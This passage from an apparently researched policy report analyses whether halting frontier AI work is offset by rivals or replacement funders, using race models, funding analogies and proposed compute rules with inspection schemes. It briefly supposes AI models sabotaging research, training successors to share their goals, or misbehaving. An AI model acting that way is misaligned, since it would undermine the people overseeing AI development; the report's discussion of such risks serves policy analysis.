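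Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, for example, the formula gives a disaster probability of 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

This model also leaves out reasons companies have to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and finds that, under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and already expects to win. When both countries fear being overtaken more than catastrophe, both race. A large lead can therefore make a halt more likely as well as safer.

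### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned a larger immediate payoff. But unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

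The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players did not choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Players who were ahead tended to choose safe development more often, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

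If companies behave like the players in the experiment, a leader's halt should make its rivals less reckless, because they see it make a safe move and are no longer as far behind. The greater danger would come from the company that halted, once it resumed and found it had lost its lead. But the players weren't running companies, and their unsafe choices endangered only themselves, whereas a developer's can endanger everyone.

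### More developers, more haste?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more companies makes a race more dangerous. Each company in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total, they put more of it into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

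If a developer leaves the race and its rivals take over its resources, the industry has the same resources in fewer hands. The model implies that the industry would then spend more on safety and less on speed, so total risk could fall even if rivals took over every chip.

In the model, a company might also race when it expects AI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would affect the company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Above a certain number of companies, all of them are in this position. A company may be right that withdrawing would not protect it, but that doesn't show that total risk would stay the same if it withdrew.

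Gan measures a developer's haste by how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before the developer accepted it. With N developers, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's chance of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term contains N because each developer causes only one Nth of the total hazard and ignores the rest. The second rises with N because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

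With three developers, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, and nine tenths of that comes from the prize. If one rule set the same pace for all three, nobody would gain an advantage by hurrying, and the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent.

| Number of developers | Hurdle per month | Compute in capability work | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
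|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth developer changes neither the pace nor the risk, because the others already put all the compute they can into capability work. The figures in the row for three developers partly result from Gan's choice of κ, which was set so that three developers would spend half their compute on capability work. The figures in the other rows are extrapolated from that case.

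The table assumes that two developers create as much total hazard as three moving at the same pace. If the pace didn't change, the two who remain would therefore make up all of the hazard removed when the third leaves. Risk still falls from 75 to 53 percent because they slow down. If each developer instead creates a fixed amount of hazard, adding developers can slow each of them down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

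Sharing capability findings could also reduce the haste. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance all of them. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can also use whatever they release.

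### When only one developer slows down

Gan also calculates what happens when one of three developers cuts its capability work to 0.06 percent of compute while the other two choose their own pace. The other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule holding all three to 0.06 percent would lower the probability to 6 percent, so one developer acting alone achieves only about 27 percent of the possible reduction.

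Leakage in the model is negative because the other two developers slow down after the halt. If they had ignored it, the probability would have fallen only to about 61 percent. Their slowing reduces cumulative hazard by about a quarter as much as the halt does directly, which gives an offset ratio of roughly −0.25. Acting alone achieves little in the model because two thirds of the original danger came from the other two developers, not because of leakage.

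Rivals slow down here because a developer with a better chance of winning has more to lose in a catastrophe and relatively less to gain by going faster. When one of N developers slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each developer keeps without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With two developers, this threshold is zero, so the other always slows. With three it is 3, the value that Gan assumes, and with five it is 15. A slight slowdown is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more developers.

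Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. A short pause may not count as such a commitment, since rivals expect the company to resume, perhaps faster than before.

Expectations are central to Fudenberg and Koh's model. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster can happen only when the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

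If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they race when the hazard from racing is lower than this. A firm that slows down alone while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth. When the hazard exceeds that amount, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival never does. When the hazard is between the two values, either outcome is possible.

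In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they kept pace with safety. But if the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down until the rival catches up earns it about 1.5 percent less than racing from the start. If it expects the rival to catch up and then slow down too, slowing down earns it more than racing. So at the same level of danger, a halt could lead to either more racing or joint restraint.

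Secrecy makes joint restraint harder. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay of L months, one can race in secret and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before the other notices. With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to rivals. Openness seems more useful when developers can repeatedly slow down or speed up, as real ones can.

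### What rivals did in 2026

OpenAI's pauses gave its competitors little time to respond. The August stop in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and the September pause 11 days. A competitor couldn't have bought chips, hired a team and trained a major model in that time, so anything it released during the pauses was probably almost finished when they began.

The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's haste. Meta's haste would count as leakage only if it were partly a response to the pause, and Meta already had its own reasons to move quickly before then.

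Anthropic also halted some work that summer, but after incidents involving its own models. The similar reasons and timing can make it look as if one company was following the other. The overlap reduced the scope for leakage, since one of OpenAI's closest competitors was also holding back.

Events in September offer better evidence that companies follow one another. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI signed up its evaluators in November.

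The matching promise covered oversight but not speed. The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with the White House on September 29 likewise calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects the accord not to slow the race. But a later slowdown could be easier to agree on if evaluators can tell each company what the others are building.

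A halt by a whole country might send a stronger signal. Karnofsky thought an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good even without international enforcement, partly because it would show other governments how seriously the United States took the threat. He had very low confidence in this view, and thought a pause would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it.

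### A comparison with carbon emissions

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. When one country makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, factories elsewhere may produce and emit more. The carbon leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home, so at a rate of 100 percent the policy would not reduce total emissions.

In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies of carbon leakage, the share of a region's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere. The estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. When the policy also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6 percent. These figures come mostly from economic models. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon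 Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined actual trade and found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage.

If leakage were 14 percent, a halt would keep most of its benefit, but the rate for AI could be higher or lower. It could be higher because AI companies compete to be first, whereas steelmakers gain no lasting advantage from producing steel early. A researcher can also take a training method to a rival in an afternoon, far less time than the years it takes to move a steelworks abroad. And a halt stops a project completely, while carbon prices have usually been low enough for factories to keep running.

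Leakage could also be lower, or negative. The danger of a training run depends on who carries it out and how, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. One of three leading AI developers could also be responsible for a third of the total danger, and it would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. It could therefore have more reason to cut back when a competitor does than a steelmaker, which has almost no effect on the climate by itself.

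## What happens when a funder, not a developer, withdraws?

A developer that halts a risky project decides how to use its staff and chips next, but a funder that withdraws has less control. An investor, foundation or government agency usually can't stop others from funding the project, so it may continue with their money. The funder may then spend the money it withdrew on something safer or something riskier.

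The effect of a funder's withdrawal on total risk depends on whether the project shrinks and where the withdrawn money goes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor planned to put $100 million into a risky AI project, and that every $100 million spent there adds 0.10 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The investor withdraws, and another investor replaces $70 million of it. The project loses only $30 million, so its risk falls by 0.03 points instead of 0.10.

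The table shows three ways the first investor could use its $100 million. It assumes that a dollar adds half as much risk at a rival developer as in the original project, and that $100 million of safety research lowers risk by 0.04 points.

| Use of the withdrawn money | Change in the project's risk | Risk from the new use | Net change | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.7 |
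| A rival developer | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 1.2 |
| Safety research | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.3 |

The offset also depends on what the second investor would otherwise have done with its $70 million. If it would have invested the money in the rival, the rival goes without it, which removes another 0.035 points and lowers the offset ratio for the bonds from 0.7 to 0.35.

Similarly, the first investor's money may add less to the rival's funding than it does in the table. If the rival would have raised 70 percent of that sum from other people anyway, and those people now invest outside AI, the rival grows by only $30 million. Its risk rises by 0.015 points instead of 0.05, and total risk falls slightly.

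### Why earmarking often fails

Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can take the place of another. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1998) explain in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* that if a donor pays for a project that a government would have carried out anyway, the foreign aid really finances whatever the government does with the money it saved.

The same thing can happen when a donor gives an AI company money for safety. Say the company planned to spend $50 million on safety research, and a donor gives it another $10 million restricted to that research. The company can spend the gift on safety, cut its own contribution to $40 million and put the $10 million it saved into training. The restriction forces the company to do more safety research only if the gift is larger than the $50 million it would have spent anyway.

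If the donor later withdraws, the company can restore its own contribution, so its safety budget need not shrink. Earmarking also fails when an investor tries to keep its money out of one dangerous project, because the company can pay for that project with other funds and use the investor's money for salaries.

Foreign aid donors similarly worried that their money for social programmes was indirectly paying for armies. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, compared aid with government spending between 1971 and 1990. In their main sample of 14 developing countries, aid was not fungible across the whole budget, and governments did not use it to lower taxes. But money for agriculture, education and health was fungible, money for the power sector was partly so, and only money for transport and communication stayed in the sector donors had chosen.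 Devarajan and his co-authors also found signs of partial fungibility in Sub-Saharan Africa.

An earmark can fail even if the recipient's total spending rises by the full amount of the gift. An AI company given $10 million for safety might increase its total spending by $10 million without doing any more safety research.

### When one donor displaces another

Fungibility also works between donors. GiveWell, which recommends charities, uses "funging" for a donation that crowds out money another funder would have given. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) estimated a chance of about 70 percent that the next programme of preventive malaria drugs would go unfunded without its usual charity. For the next distribution of bednets, the estimate was about 40 percent, because more funders were willing to pay for bednets.

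The chance that another funder steps in depends on the place as well as the programme. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* estimates that if GiveWell stopped funding preventive drugs in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, there would be a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in, compared with 65 percent in Togo. GiveWell also considers what those funders would otherwise do with their money, and estimates that the Global Fund's alternative spending is about 14 percent as valuable as the drugs.

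With these figures, a donor can claim about 44 percent of the programme's apparent benefit in Togo (1 − 0.65 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.44) and about 83 percent in Sokoto. A funder that withdraws from a harmful project should make the same calculation about the harm it claims to have prevented.

A funder can also attract money from other funders, which GiveWell calls leverage. In its example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads the government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government could have saved 250 by spending its share on something else, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. If the charity withdrew, the pill programme would lose $10,000, twice what the charity had been giving. An AI project could likewise lose more than the departing investor's own money if other investors had joined only because they trusted that investor.

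GiveWell admits that its probabilities are subjective guesses, so evidence of what happens when a funder stays away has to come from cases where one did.

### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998, James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's cell types. The research was controversial because it used human embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal money for work on existing cell lines but not for creating or studying new ones. States and private donors could still pay for either.

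This was a withdrawal only compared with what scientists had expected, since the previous administration had invited applications for federal grants but had not yet awarded any. Researchers still saw the policy as a restriction because most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells and few were useful for developing treatments.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the restriction's effect by counting the papers that cited 16 founding papers in the field. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, another area of biology that had its breakthrough in the United States in 1998 but faced no such restriction. In both fields, they compared the number of citing papers by American authors with the number by authors elsewhere, before and after 2001.

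On this measure, American stem cell research fell 51 percent short in 2001 and 59 percent short in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall was 29 percent, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The figures compare Americans with everyone else, so they don't show how much research the world lost. Part of the gap could reflect scientists abroad doing more research. Furman and colleagues also point out that uncertainty about the coming policy, as well as the policy itself, may have discouraged researchers.

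State governments promised money, but it came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005, and by 2007 only a small part of the approved state funding had reached researchers. Private donors moved faster. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the policy, though they say precise figures are hard to get.

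Replacement money did not reach everyone. Output fell about 33 percent short on average at the 25 leading American universities, compared with 46 percent at other American institutions. After 2003, the leading universities recovered almost completely and the others only partly. Americans who worked with foreign partners fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, probably because their partners had easier access to money and cells.

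The new money also bought less research per dollar than the old. A scientist who had federal money for approved cells and private money for new ones had to keep two physically separate laboratories. Scientists couldn't use equipment bought with federal money for the restricted work, which made that money less fungible.

*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the restriction increased stem cell funding worldwide by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to give. That may be true in the long run, but the new money clearly did not make up for the missing federal money in the first three years. A funder's withdrawal can therefore delay a project by years even if others eventually replace every dollar.

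### The pause in gain-of-function research

In 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function experiments, in the sense used here, make a virus more contagious or more deadly to learn how dangerous strains might arise in nature, and they could themselves cause a catastrophe. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, announced the pause in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause lasted until December 2017.

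The U.S. moratorium on funding high-risk virus research stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Some researchers waited only two months. GBH's *NIH allows restart of MERS research that had been questioned* (2014) describes scientists who were adapting the MERS virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. They argued that their changes would make the virus worse for mice but probably not for people, and a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments agreed that coronavirus work should continue.

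The 10 exempted projects went ahead with federal funding because officials approved them, so they don't show how often another funder takes over when one withdraws. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that an agency could grant a waiver only for research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

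We know less about the other 11 projects. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, the head of the NIH, called them "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reports that officials had still not decided what to do with a handful of the influenza and MERS studies. Neither article describes where the money went. The NIH presumably spent it on other research, most of which would have been far less dangerous than making a flu virus more contagious.

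Two scientists described what happened to their own work. One was Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist with American funding, who was ordered to stop some of his bird flu experiments and did not ask for a waiver. Three years later, he hoped to resubmit the proposals, which suggests that no other funder had fully taken them over.

Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that during the pause his team had used a system without live virus to identify mutations that help bird flu viruses adapt to mammalian cells. Once the pause ended, the team planned to propose testing how those mutations affect the replication of the virus itself. The pause therefore made his work safer for a time, but it also left him with a list of mutations to test in the riskier experiments.

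The pause applied to every federal agency, so a scientist who lost funding from one could not get it from another. It did not apply to private funders. According to Inverse, the White House could only encourage researchers without federal money to stop. Epstein says the later American policies also cover only government-funded research, and that extending them to privately funded research would take new regulations or a new law.

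A project can become more dangerous when private donors replace its federal funding, because federal officials no longer review the work. Suppose donors keep the project going at 70 percent of its original size, and the work becomes 1.5 times as dangerous without that review. The project then carries 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times its original risk. The withdrawal has increased total risk, even before counting the effects of whatever the government does with the money.

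### Many investors, few safety donors

None of these cases measures how much withdrawn funding others replace in AI. Replacement probably differs a great deal between the companies that build models and independent safety researchers. A leading developer can raise money from investment funds, technology companies and, once it has listed its shares as Anthropic has, the public. Independent safety research appears to depend on far fewer donors, so it is more like GiveWell's malaria drugs than its bednets.

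An investor who sells existing shares on the stock market takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys them. The sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price and the company later needs to sell new shares.

Refusing to buy new shares has a more direct effect, though it can still be small. Suppose a company expects to raise $10 billion, and an investor who would have bought 5 percent of the offering declines. If the company can still sell every share by lowering the price by 1 percent, it raises $9.9 billion. The investor has withheld $500 million, but the company has lost only $100 million because other investors have replaced 80 percent of the withheld money.

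Money tied to a particular deal may be harder to replace, as with the billion dollars Disney withheld after OpenAI closed Sora. Smaller developers are also more vulnerable to a funder's withdrawal, since they may have only one or two investors willing to pay for a large training run.

A foundation that decides to leave AI altogether could raise total risk. Suppose it had planned to buy $10 million of new shares in a leading developer and give $10 million to independent safety groups. If others replace 90 percent of the investment but only 30 percent of the grants, the developer loses $1 million and the safety groups lose $7 million. Ignoring what the foundation does with the money next, total risk rises if a dollar of safety research reduces risk more than one-seventh as much as a dollar for the developer increases it.

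The foundation would do better to withdraw only from the developer and give that $10 million to safety as well. The gift would displace some donations from others, but displacement should be limited, as replacement is, because there are few other donors. If the gift displaced donations at the same 30 percent rate, safety groups would gain $7 million and the developer would still lose $1 million.

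The delay before replacement funding arrives also matters more for safety groups. American stem cell research took until about 2007 to catch up, and the best-known universities recovered first. A large safety organisation with a famous director might likewise find a new donor within a year, but a group of five researchers with six months' savings might close before then, and some of its members might take jobs in capability work. A donor who arrived three years later would have to pay to build a new group.

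A donor's departure can also influence other donors. If they believe it left because the research was poor, they may leave too, and the group would lose more than the original grant. If they believe it left for unrelated reasons, such as a fall in its wealth, they may be more willing to fill the gap.

Funders could measure some of this. GiveWell looked at bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had paid for some of them. An AI investor or a safety donor could likewise list the projects it declined or left and track their budgets for a few years. It would also need to trace the source of any replacement money, because a grant that would otherwise have gone to another safety group adds nothing to the total amount of safety research.

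## What rules could keep the freed resources from restoring the risk?

Developers that halted projects in 2026 decided for themselves what to do with the freed chips. A government could instead decide this in advance. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could use to slow the most advanced AI development. The rules differ in where the freed compute goes and how hard that is to check.

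The simplest rule is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. An inspector would have to confirm that no chips were training or improving models. The pause wouldn't stop all progress, since companies could stockpile training data and engineers would keep finding ways to run models on fewer chips.

Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability work. A developer that started from Gan's reference case would have to move nine tenths of its capability compute, slightly more than half of it to customers and the rest to safety research. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, it would fall to about 32 percent of its former level. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research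 would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability work. In that case, the pace would fall only to about 45 percent. To enforce the minimums, inspectors would need to know what every large job on the developer's chips was for.

A government could also limit the AI models that companies use in their own research, for example to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule frees no compute from capability work, but researchers would have weaker AI systems helping them. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Inspectors would have to look at what a model was doing and judge whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this rule or minimum shares, but not both.

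The last option is a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and each company would choose how to stay below the limit. It could slow down, withdraw a model that had misbehaved, or switch to a safer but less efficient training method. The AI Futures Project thinks this option would work best if done well. But nobody can observe the risk directly, so companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

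### How the rules compare

Gan tested versions of these rules in the scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also tested a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, and a minimum for safety research that takes chips only from customers. The last rule causes no delay, and each of the others delays progress by up to a year.

Nobody knows how well safety research works, so Gan repeated the test with ten sets of assumptions about its effects. In some, a month of research achieves either more or less than in the main scenario. In others, findings lose value as models improve, or the danger continues after the period ends.

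| Rule | Where the compute goes | What an inspector must observe | Fall in probability, main scenario (points) | Range across ten versions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | Customers and safety research | What each job is for, and that safety work is published | 58.6 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause with safety research | Safety research | That capability work has stopped and safety compute does safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
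| Safety minimum alone | From customers to safety research | What each job is for, and that safety work is published | 29.1 | 7.4 to 43.7 |
| Pause with all compute to customers | Customers | That no chips train or improve models | 12.3 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Risk ceiling | Safety research | The risk itself | 10.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 |
| Older models for research | Stays in capability work | Which models researchers use | 6.8 | −12.1 to 36.0 |

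A negative number means that the rule raises the probability of catastrophe. The two pauses stop the same work, but in the main scenario the one that moves the freed compute to safety research lowers that probability by more than four times as much. It is also harder to inspect, because inspectors have to recognise safety research.

### Why slowing down late does worse

A risk ceiling and a limit on research models both slow progress mainly near the end of the period, when models are most capable. In Gan's scenario, companies running at full speed reach the ceiling in month 13 of 18, then slow down and move the freed compute to safety research. By then, as with a late pause, waiting is more dangerous and safety research has less risk left to reduce.

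If safety research is less productive than expected, the companies must wait longer before they can advance without breaking the ceiling. At half the expected productivity, the ceiling delays progress by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months. Even a low hazard can add up to a large risk over that long. The ceiling allows a hazard of 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, so staying at it for 20 months would by itself give a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

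The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers to slow down late, partly because smarter AI systems could then help with safety research. This argument holds in two of Gan's versions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe by 65.0 points, compared with 63.2 for minimum shares. If its productivity instead grows with compute, the reductions are 73.7 and 70.9 points.

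The ceiling gains only two or three points in these favourable cases and can lose far more in the others. When a month of research achieves half as much as expected, minimum shares lower the probability by 34.7 points, while the ceiling raises it by 20.8. So a government that doesn't know how productive safety research will be has good reason to choose minimum shares.

A ceiling could reduce risk much more if companies prepared for it. Gan describes a policy in which a company first puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can keep the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If all the rest goes to safety research, the company stays below the same ceiling and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 2 percent, compared with about 65 percent if companies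 slow down only when they reach the ceiling.

Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months. A version that disrupts customers less starts with seven and a half months of safety research, then gives about 21 percent of compute to capability work, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. It leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Both versions assume that findings from early models still protect later ones. If that assumption holds, a regulator that wants a ceiling should also require safety research long before any company reaches the ceiling.

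### Limiting one project or limiting the total

Emissions trading shows why it matters whether a rule limits one project or the total. A government issues a fixed number of allowances, each of which permits one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. When a power plant closes, its owner can sell the allowances it no longer needs, and another plant can use them to emit more. Economists call this the waterbed effect. When companies use all the allowances, a closure lowers total emissions only if someone cancels the ones it frees.

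A cap on capability compute can have the same effect. Suppose a developer uses all 50 units of compute it is allowed for capability work, then halts a project that took 20 units. Under the cap, it can move those 20 units to other capability projects, which keeps the total at 50. To prevent this, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 30.

A restriction on a single project is weaker still, because it doesn't limit total compute. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the compute that Astra lost went to the company's other models. Even so, total risk can fall if the other projects are less dangerous.

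A cap set as a share of a company's compute also allows more capability work as the company's total compute grows. If that total doubles every six months, 5 percent of it a year from now will equal 20 percent of today's total. Keeping a halted project's compute out of capability work permanently would therefore require a cap on the absolute amount used for that work, or a share that falls as the company installs more chips.

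Lowering a cap leaves the chips physically ready for training, so proposals for verified halts would make them harder to use. The AI Futures Project mentions leaving chips idle or having them run calculations that prove they are busy. Engineers could also alter data centres so their chips can run models but not train them, which would let companies keep serving customers. If countries had to halt quickly without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

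Chips held back in these ways could still allow very fast progress once a halt ended. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both countries would lose chips if the agreement collapsed. Destroying chips is the closest equivalent to cancelling an emissions allowance, but it would make little sense for a pause of a few weeks, because the developer plans to use the chips again afterwards.

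### Telling safety research from capability work

According to Gan, inspectors can tell training from inference more easily than they can tell safety research from capability work. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and this traffic is evidence of what they are doing. The AI Futures Project suggests that inspectors could observe the traffic with devices called network taps, though they would have to protect customers' privacy.

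But inference can also contribute to training. A model can produce practice data or attempt thousands of tasks, and the company can then train another model on the results. If an outside firm did this and sold the results back, the company could count the work as serving a customer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. Inspectors inside the companies would check compliance, with help from whistleblowers.

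Safety research is harder to classify because much of it also improves capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and code from research done with their safety compute, which would avoid most of this problem. A company that secretly used this compute for capability work would then be paying for research that all its competitors could also use.

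However, companies wouldn't want to use their latest training methods in experiments they had to publish, so they might learn less about their newest models from the research. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built, if an auditor agreed. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability work. The minimum could rise to 25 percent once the system was producing useful safety research.

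In one of the ten versions, Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute advances capability. A pause with safety research then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48.7 points instead of 54.8. Minimum shares still lower it by 58.6 points, because the share left for capability work shrinks to offset the extra progress. But the risk ceiling now raises the probability by 23.9 points. A company at the ceiling can no longer slow down enough by stopping capability work alone. It also has to cut safety research, so it learns more slowly when it most needs the protection.

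### Agreements between countries

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a purely American slowdown could gain roughly that much time. In Gan's two-country model, the follower starts only six months behind but also needs a year to catch a halted leader, because it has fewer of the leader's methods left to absorb as the gap closes.

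If the follower keeps racing, some domestic rules in the leading country can raise the world's probability of catastrophe. That probability is 80 percent when both countries race. It rises to 97 percent if the leader adopts a risk ceiling and to 87 percent if the leader's researchers have to use older models. It falls to 41 percent if the leader sets minimum shares that leave 5 percent of compute for capability work and 25 percent for safety research.

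If both countries pause for two years and continue safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 7 percent. This figure applies only if the first country to reach the final level of capability ends the danger from the other. If both countries have to reach that level, the same pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

An agreement also has to discourage each country from secretly resuming work. Gan gives each country a value of C from a joint pause, R from a race, and T from a secret advance that succeeds. Inspectors find secret work at a rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which a finding still comes early enough to respond. A country that cheats is therefore caught in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), in which case both countries race. Cheating doesn't pay if

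(1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T ≤ C

which is the same as

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

In the main example, C is 2.5, R is 1 and T is 3.2, so the logarithm is 0.383. With 12 months to respond, m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of finding the work in time, but the chance of returning to a race is enough to make cheating unattractive.

Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m in the same units, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. So neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level of monitoring, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond. They have more than that at first, but the available time shrinks as the follower installs more chips.

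| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

If compute doubles every six months, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, even if neither country has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as when the pause began. If compute doubles every three months, this happens after month 10.9. If neither country added any chips, the time the trailing country needs to catch up wouldn't shrink. A limit on total compute could therefore make a pause easier to maintain and prevent displacement while it lasts.

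Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. The countries could also extend the agreement to month 25.5 by committing to the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This would make the pause more valuable to both sides, so they would have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring.

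These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. In the main scenario, where the risks are much higher, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower knows this. Countries that are more alike have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to work at the original cost of monitoring.

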